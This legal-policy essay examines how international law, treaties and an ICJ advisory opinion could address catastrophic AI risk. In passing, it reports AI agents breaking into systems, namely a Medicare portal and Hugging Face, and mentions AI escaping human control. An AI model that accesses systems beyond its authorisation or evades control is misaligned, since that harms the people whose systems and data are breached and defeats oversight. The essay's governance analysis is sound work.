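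States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber intrusion can break. The Dutch government considers it a binding obligation in its own right and cites the judgment Nicaragua won against the United States. Britain has denied since 2018 that a separate rule exists for cyber operations. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, attributes the disagreement to the fact that a state accepting the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions but loses freedom to conduct its own.

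Even if the rule exists, the breach may fall outside it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of cyber law by international experts, recognises two ways to violate a state's sovereignty, which are infringing its territorial integrity and interfering with inherently governmental functions. If an agent copied files without damaging equipment or interrupting a service, its actions would be hard to place in either category.

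Australia's better claim would be that the United States failed to exercise due diligence over a company on its territory. Australia would have to show what American officials knew, or should have known, before June. Most of the incidents that van Benthem lists became public only after that. If a similar agent broke into another government's systems next year, the injured state would have a much stronger case, because Washington would already know about the Medicare breach.

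The portal breach did little harm. Australia could ask for the cost of its investigation, an apology and assurances that American regulators would prevent another breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra, so the United States might also argue that Australian officials made matters worse.

The Court could not hear any of this without American consent, even though Australia accepted the optional clause in 2002. Whether Australia could sue depends mostly on where the developer is based. The British and Canadian exclusions for Commonwealth members would have blocked a claim over an agent from a company in London or Toronto, but Australia could have sued the Netherlands over one from Amsterdam. In this case, Australia has more to gain from applying its own law to OpenAI, which it can do without American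 consent.

### What a treaty clause on AI would have to say

States could remove most of these obstacles in one treaty, if they wanted to. Earlier cases suggest what the text would need:

- **Duties of conduct.** The treaty should require each party to license or supervise frontier developers, make them assess specified dangers before training and release, and report serious incidents to other parties within days. It should state that a party breaches these duties by not performing them, whether or not harm follows. That would dispose of the argument from the 2007 judgment.
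- **A right for every party to complain.** The Court inferred this right from the Torture and Genocide Conventions over strong dissents. Article 33 of the European Convention shows that drafters can write it down in one sentence.
- **A direct path to the Court.** Article IX of the Genocide Convention would be a better model than the Torture Convention, whose six-month wait is a long time in this field. A few weeks' notice would be enough to let the respondent answer.
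- **Coverage of unreleased systems.** Exemptions for research and national security, like those in the Council of Europe's convention, would exclude much of what a claimant would want the judges to examine.
- **Access to evidence.** Without inspections or a duty to hand over test results, a claimant would depend on leaks and on what companies chose to publish.

The treaty should also let one party sue another even if other states with frontier developers are not part of the case. Otherwise, respondents will repeat Judge Tomka's objection from the Marshall Islands cases.

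Reservations could still defeat all of this, because a treaty that did not mention them would probably let a state opt out of the court clause, as Rwanda did. Article 34 of the Council of Europe's convention avoids the problem by banning all reservations except one for federal states. The drafters could be that strict because they had left out any court. A government may also leave that convention on about three months' notice. A treaty with a court clause would need a longer notice period, so that a respondent could not leave soon after receiving a complaint, and a rule that leaving does not affect responsibility for earlier breaches.

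Putting the court clause in an optional protocol would attract more parties but give less protection. The United States accepted such a protocol to the 1963 treaty on consular relations and used it to sue Iran over the hostages taken at the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. It withdrew from the protocol in 2005, a year after Mexico had won a judgment under it on behalf of Mexicans on death row.

The law of the sea convention is the best precedent for getting many governments to accept compulsory procedures. It bans most reservations, though parties may exclude certain disputes, including those about military activities. Coastal states accepted the procedures as part of a bargain that also gave them rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Even with that bargain, the United States never joined. An AI treaty would have to offer something comparable, perhaps access to advanced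 chips or models.

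## Could a UN body ask for an opinion on AI risk?

An AI treaty that gave a court jurisdiction over disputes would take years to negotiate, and the countries with the leading AI companies might never join it. An advisory opinion on existing law would not need their consent. But an authorised body has to request one, and none appears to have done so for AI. No draft resolution requesting such an opinion seems to have reached the General Assembly, and no government appears to have asked a regional human rights court for one.

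### What lawyers and campaigners have asked for instead

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology leaders' own warnings about it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts who publish statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than a hundred specialists signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI. Such a statement needs no UN vote, but a government can dismiss it as the view of professors.

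In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden come closest to the argument a government would have to make in court. They contend that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction.

Campaigners mostly want new rules. In September 2025 ten Nobel laureates and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly, were among those who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the letter suggested that nations could draft limits, global forums endorse them, and governments eventually negotiate a binding treaty. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a ban. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes six outcomes for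 the UN's talks on AI, including a shared framework for evaluating the most capable systems, but none of them is a court opinion.

This is understandable, since a court can only describe the law, and campaigners think the law is inadequate. The nuclear and climate campaigners turned to the Court only after decades of disappointing treaty talks, whereas the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance only in July 2026.

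### A question on the climate model

A request based on the 2023 climate resolution might read:

> Taking into account in particular the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN Charter, and the duties to exercise due diligence and to prevent significant harm to other States:
>
> (a) What obligations do States have under international law to assess, monitor and reduce the risk that artificial intelligence systems developed or operated within their jurisdiction or control will cause widespread loss of life in other States, whether through misuse or because the systems escape human control?
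>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for a State that breaches these obligations, including where no harm has yet occurred?

The question is clearly a legal one, as required. It names no government, so the consent objection that divided the judges in the Chagos case would be weak, even though most of the leading developers are known to be in the United States and China.

Part (b) deliberately departs from the climate text. In 2023 the Assembly asked about states that "have caused significant harm", but those words would apply to no state here, because no state's AI policy has yet caused a catastrophe. The verbs in part (a) describe conduct that a government either carries out today or does not. This makes it harder for the Court to answer, as it did about genocide in 2007, that a state breaches a duty of prevention only when the event occurs.

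Precision is a bigger problem. The draft avoids "superintelligence", which no treaty defines. The judges could define "artificial intelligence systems" using Article 2 of the Council of Europe's convention. But the draft does not say how probable a disaster must be before a state has to act, and the judges might not say either.

The climate opinion also shows that it matters which part of the question raises an issue. Small islands wanted the judges to say what large emitters owed them in particular. As Papadaki explains, the judges accepted that such states faced greater threats but held that those threats "do not fall within the scope of question (b)", because they concerned states' primary obligations and question (b) covered only the consequences of breaching them. Countries without an AI industry that want to know whether others must warn them about dangerous incidents should therefore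 ask in part (a), which would cover obligations.

The draft covers both military and commercial systems. Limiting it to civilian AI would win votes from governments that object to outside scrutiny of their weapons programmes, but the Court could not then address some of the most dangerous uses.

### What the existing law would give the judges

The judges who gave the climate opinion could interpret three climate treaties and years of decisions by their parties. Judges asked about AI would have much less to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) surveys instruments such as the G7's code of conduct for developers and the work of a UN advisory body, but only the Council of Europe's convention is binding. The Paris Agreement also let the climate judges measure national plans against a limit of 1.5°C, and no AI treaty contains a comparable target.

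The judges would therefore have to rely mostly on the customary duty of prevention, and they would first have to decide whether it extends beyond the environment. They could draw a narrow rule from cyber law. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, due diligence is more limited in cyberspace than in environmental law. Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* quotes a summary of this view, under which a state need not prevent or even monitor harmful operations, and its duty applies only when the harm is serious and the state knows about it. In UN talks on cyber security, governments have also described the duty not to let others use their territory for attacks as a voluntary norm.

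However, the Lieber Institute points out that the Court embraced the general nature of due diligence in 2025. According to an article on Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. If the judges adopted the narrow cyber rule, a government could avoid responsibility by not looking for dangerous activity. They would probably resist that for a technology capable of mass killing, and they could rely on *Corfu Channel* to do so.

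The right to life offers another basis. Druzin and colleagues start from the Human Rights Committee's 2018 statement that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. They add that the threat need not come from a person, since the Strasbourg Court has applied the duty to natural disasters. The duty to regulate dangerous activities, which that court applied to the rubbish tip in Istanbul, covers their licensing, operation and security. Under that standard, a state that licensed power plants but let anyone train an AI system that could design pathogens would struggle to defend itself.

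Druzin and colleagues' argument is weak on uncertain threats. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution explicitly only for environmental dangers. When the threat is to particular individuals, the Strasbourg Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues extend precaution to AI by arguing that the right to life must be effective in practice.

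They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats that rising seas might pose to Torres Strait islanders in ten to fifteen years. But the Committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. An AI claim might fail for the same reason.

A state that supported the request might not need the precautionary principle. The climate judges said that due diligence already requires a government to heed plausible signs of danger. If that rule applies to AI, it provides most of what Druzin and colleagues want from precaution.

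### Which UN body could ask

The UN bodies that have spoken most about AI, including the Secretary-General, the High Commissioner for Human Rights and the new scientific panel on AI, cannot request an advisory opinion. Of the bodies that can, the General Assembly is the obvious choice.

| Body | What it could ask about AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Any legal question | Finding sponsors and a majority |
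| Security Council | Any legal question | One veto is enough to block a request |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Duties concerning communications networks | Deaths from misuse or loss of control are outside its field |
| UNESCO | Duties concerning AI in education, science and culture | Its AI text is a non-binding recommendation |
| World Health Organization | Duties to report outbreaks, including of engineered diseases | The Court rejected its 1993 question about nuclear weapons |

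The Security Council has asked for only one opinion, on Namibia in 1970, when Britain and the Soviet Union abstained instead of using their vetoes. It does discuss AI, and on 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). But the United States seems very unlikely to let a request through. The Council's interest in AI would not stop the General Assembly from asking. The Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a matter the Council is dealing with, but the Court held in its opinion on Israel's barrier that a request for an opinion is not such a recommendation.

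The specialised agencies would have to pass the test that the WHO failed in 1996, which is based on the functions in an agency's constitution. The ITU organises the UN's annual AI for Good summit, and UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the Recommendation the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. Neither the summit nor the Recommendation shows that the agency's work depends on whether governments must prevent an AI catastrophe. A narrower question could succeed, such as what the WHO's members must tell it if a laboratory finds that an AI system has helped someone make a dangerous virus.

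The Economic and Social Council, a UN organ with 54 members, is a better option than any of these agencies. The Assembly has authorised it to request opinions, and its responsibilities under the Charter include human rights. The Council could plausibly ask about the right to life, though not about every part of the draft question. It has requested two opinions, both about the immunity of UN human rights experts.

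Governments could also create a body with a clearer claim to request an opinion. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the UN's AI advisory body, call for an international AI agency in an article on Singapore Law Watch. Another article, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, examines four models and favours an intergovernmental organisation that includes experts and civil society. The General Assembly could authorise such an agency to request opinions from the Court, as it did the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because the Court read the WHO's functions narrowly, the founders would need to state that the agency's functions include supervising governments' legal duties on AI safety. But an Assembly majority willing to create and authorise the agency could request the opinion itself, years earlier.

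### Asking another court

Small states would find it hard to copy, for AI risk, the commission that took climate change to the law of the sea tribunal. That tribunal can deal with AI only in matters concerning the sea, such as an autonomous ship or an attack on undersea cables.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights is more promising. Costa Rica, the claimant imagined in the previous section, belongs to the Organization of American States and could ask the court for an opinion without persuading anyone else. According to the court's 2023 annual report, Mexico asked in November 2022 about the activities of private arms companies and their effects on human rights. A question about AI developers would have much the same structure, since it would also concern companies whose products others may use to kill people abroad.

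The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has gone further than the European Court of Human Rights on cross-border harm. In a 2017 advisory opinion, it said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the activity that caused the damage took place on its territory or under its control. It also said that states must act with precaution to protect life from possible serious and irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty.

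The United States belongs to the Organization of American States, although it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interprets the American Declaration of 1948 as a source of obligations for every member, which the US government disputes. An opinion could therefore address the country with the most important AI companies, but the US government would almost certainly ignore it. The opinion would not cover China, which is not a member.

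The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can also request opinions. Its office for freedom of expression consulted the public in 2026 while preparing standards on AI, and CELE's *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026) is one of the responses. The consultation concerned speech, not catastrophic risk, but it shows that a body able to request opinions is already working on AI. In Africa, the lawyers' union that requested an opinion on climate change could request one on AI without any government's support.

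### The evidence a court would use

When the Assembly requests an opinion, the UN Secretariat sends the judges a file of documents. For a request about AI, the most important documents would probably come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Assembly created. The panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report presented evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

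On 21 September the panel followed this with a brief on the risk of losing human control, which drew on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, says the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, says the panel warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

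The judges could also consult the International AI Safety Report, which about thirty governments have backed. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, says that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, with some considering it implausible and others likely. Bengio chairs that report too, so the two are less independent than they look.

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main body | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988 | UN scientific panel, first report in 2026 |
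| Role of governments | They approve summaries line by line | They appoint the members |
| Central finding | Human emissions are already causing serious harm | Safeguards are failing, and there is a small chance of catastrophe |
| Experts' agreement on the main danger | Very wide | Limited |

Line-by-line approval greatly helped the climate judges, because governments could hardly dispute findings they had already accepted. The AI panel's September brief, by contrast, came out as an advance, unedited text. Some of this difference will remain even with more time. After a meeting of experts in July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. It concluded that no single institution could produce global scientific agreement on the risks.

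The judges could find a duty without such agreement. They would need to find a risk of significant harm, and agents have already broken into other people's systems. Disagreement would matter more when the judges described what the duty requires, and they would have less reason than in 2025 to call the standard "stringent".

In an AI request, the judges would also have to decide whether a very small probability is enough when the possible harm is unlimited, because the panel identified a slight chance of irreversible catastrophe. The climate judges did not have to decide this. The answer would matter for engineered pathogens too, and getting it may be the best legal reason for asking.

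### Votes in the Assembly

The Assembly has addressed how law applies to AI, but only for armed forces. In December 2024 it affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to decommissioning. That resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), expressly leaves out civilian AI. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* explains that, under the resolution, the Secretary-General collected governments' views and annexed them to a report. The Court would find that annex useful in judging what states believe the law to be. The Assembly's main text on civilian AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, sets goals and principles but creates no rules. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) recounts its adoption.

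By September 2026 many leaders wanted AI governance to go beyond principles. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" and called for independent checks and agreed limits (Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026)). Two weeks later, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres then called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech to the Assembly, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls.

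President Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. But an American vote against a request for an opinion would not stop it. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 137 to 12 to ask the International Court of Justice for an urgent opinion on Israel, although the United States voted against it (Human Rights Voices, 2024).

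China's position is harder to predict. It has supported a central role for the UN in governing AI, and in 2024 it sponsored an Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But it does not accept the Court's jurisdiction in contentious cases, and it opposed the law of the sea tribunal's climate opinion, arguing that the tribunal had no power to give it. China would probably welcome a discussion of access to AI but dislike a ruling on how governments must supervise their own developers.

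The 22 countries could form a core group, as 18 did for climate change, but none of them has its survival as visibly at stake as Vanuatu does. Many poorer governments also worry more about being left out of AI than about an AI catastrophe. When asked in July 2026 how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table", Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, began by conceding that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Requesting an opinion is one of the few steps on AI that countries without AI companies could take by outvoting those that have them. To win those countries' votes, the sponsors might have to ask about access to AI as well as its dangers, which would make the opinion broader and vaguer.

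### How an opinion could help or backfire

An opinion would help most if the judges settled whether the duty of prevention covers dangers outside the environment. If they found that it does, much of what they said about climate change would apply to AI, including the duties to assess major projects in advance and to supervise private companies. Governments would then already be obliged to supervise AI developers, and negotiators could concentrate on inspections and thresholds. The judges might also find that states must co-operate on AI, as they found for climate change. The United States would not have to sign any agreement, but refusing even to discuss international controls would be hard to reconcile with a duty to seek agreement in good faith.

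At the pace of the climate case, a request made in March 2027 would produce an opinion in the summer of 2029. The Court can move faster when the requesting body says the matter is urgent. In 1988 it took eight weeks to answer a question about the American attempt to close the Palestinian mission to the UN. But that was a narrow question about one agreement, and a rushed AI case would leave governments and judges little time to understand the science. A long case could also do harm if governments used it as an excuse to put off negotiations.

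The greater danger is that the court gives an answer that AI developers' governments would like. In 2008 the General Assembly, at Serbia's request, asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The Security Council was deadlocked over Kosovo, according to United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ*. Serbia hoped the court would find the declaration unlawful, but two years later the judges replied that it had not violated international law, because no rule prohibited it. The nuclear weapons opinion has a similar weakness, since the nuclear powers can cite its finding that no rule bans the weapons comprehensively.

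If the Assembly asked whether states may allow companies to build superintelligence, the judges would very likely say that no rule forbids it. That answer would be correct, and companies and their governments would quote it for years. The draft question avoids this by asking what states must do, but the judges could still give a minimal answer, such as the narrow duty in the Tallinn Manual. That would leave supporters worse off than they are now, when they can argue that states must do more.

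Even a good opinion might change little. Mann (2026), in *But the Court Is Only a Court*, warns against hiding behind law that nobody can enforce when it is most needed, and against relying on it to find what could bring about change. *Introduction to Symposium on the Contours and Limits of Advisory Opinions* called the Chagos opinion one "with teeth" when a settlement seemed near, but the treaty that followed has stalled. Governments with leading AI companies have more at stake than Britain did in the islands, and no tribunal is in place to turn an opinion into a binding ruling against them.

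The sponsors could reduce the risk of a bad answer by going to the Assembly for a resolution first. The resolution could affirm that international law, including the duty to prevent harm abroad, applies to civilian AI, as the Assembly has already done in more general terms for military AI. The Assembly could also ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the point. The judges look for evidence of what states accept as law, and there is very little of it on civilian AI so far. A large majority for the resolution would help the judges extend the duty to civilian AI. If the vote were close, the sponsors would know to wait before requesting an opinion.
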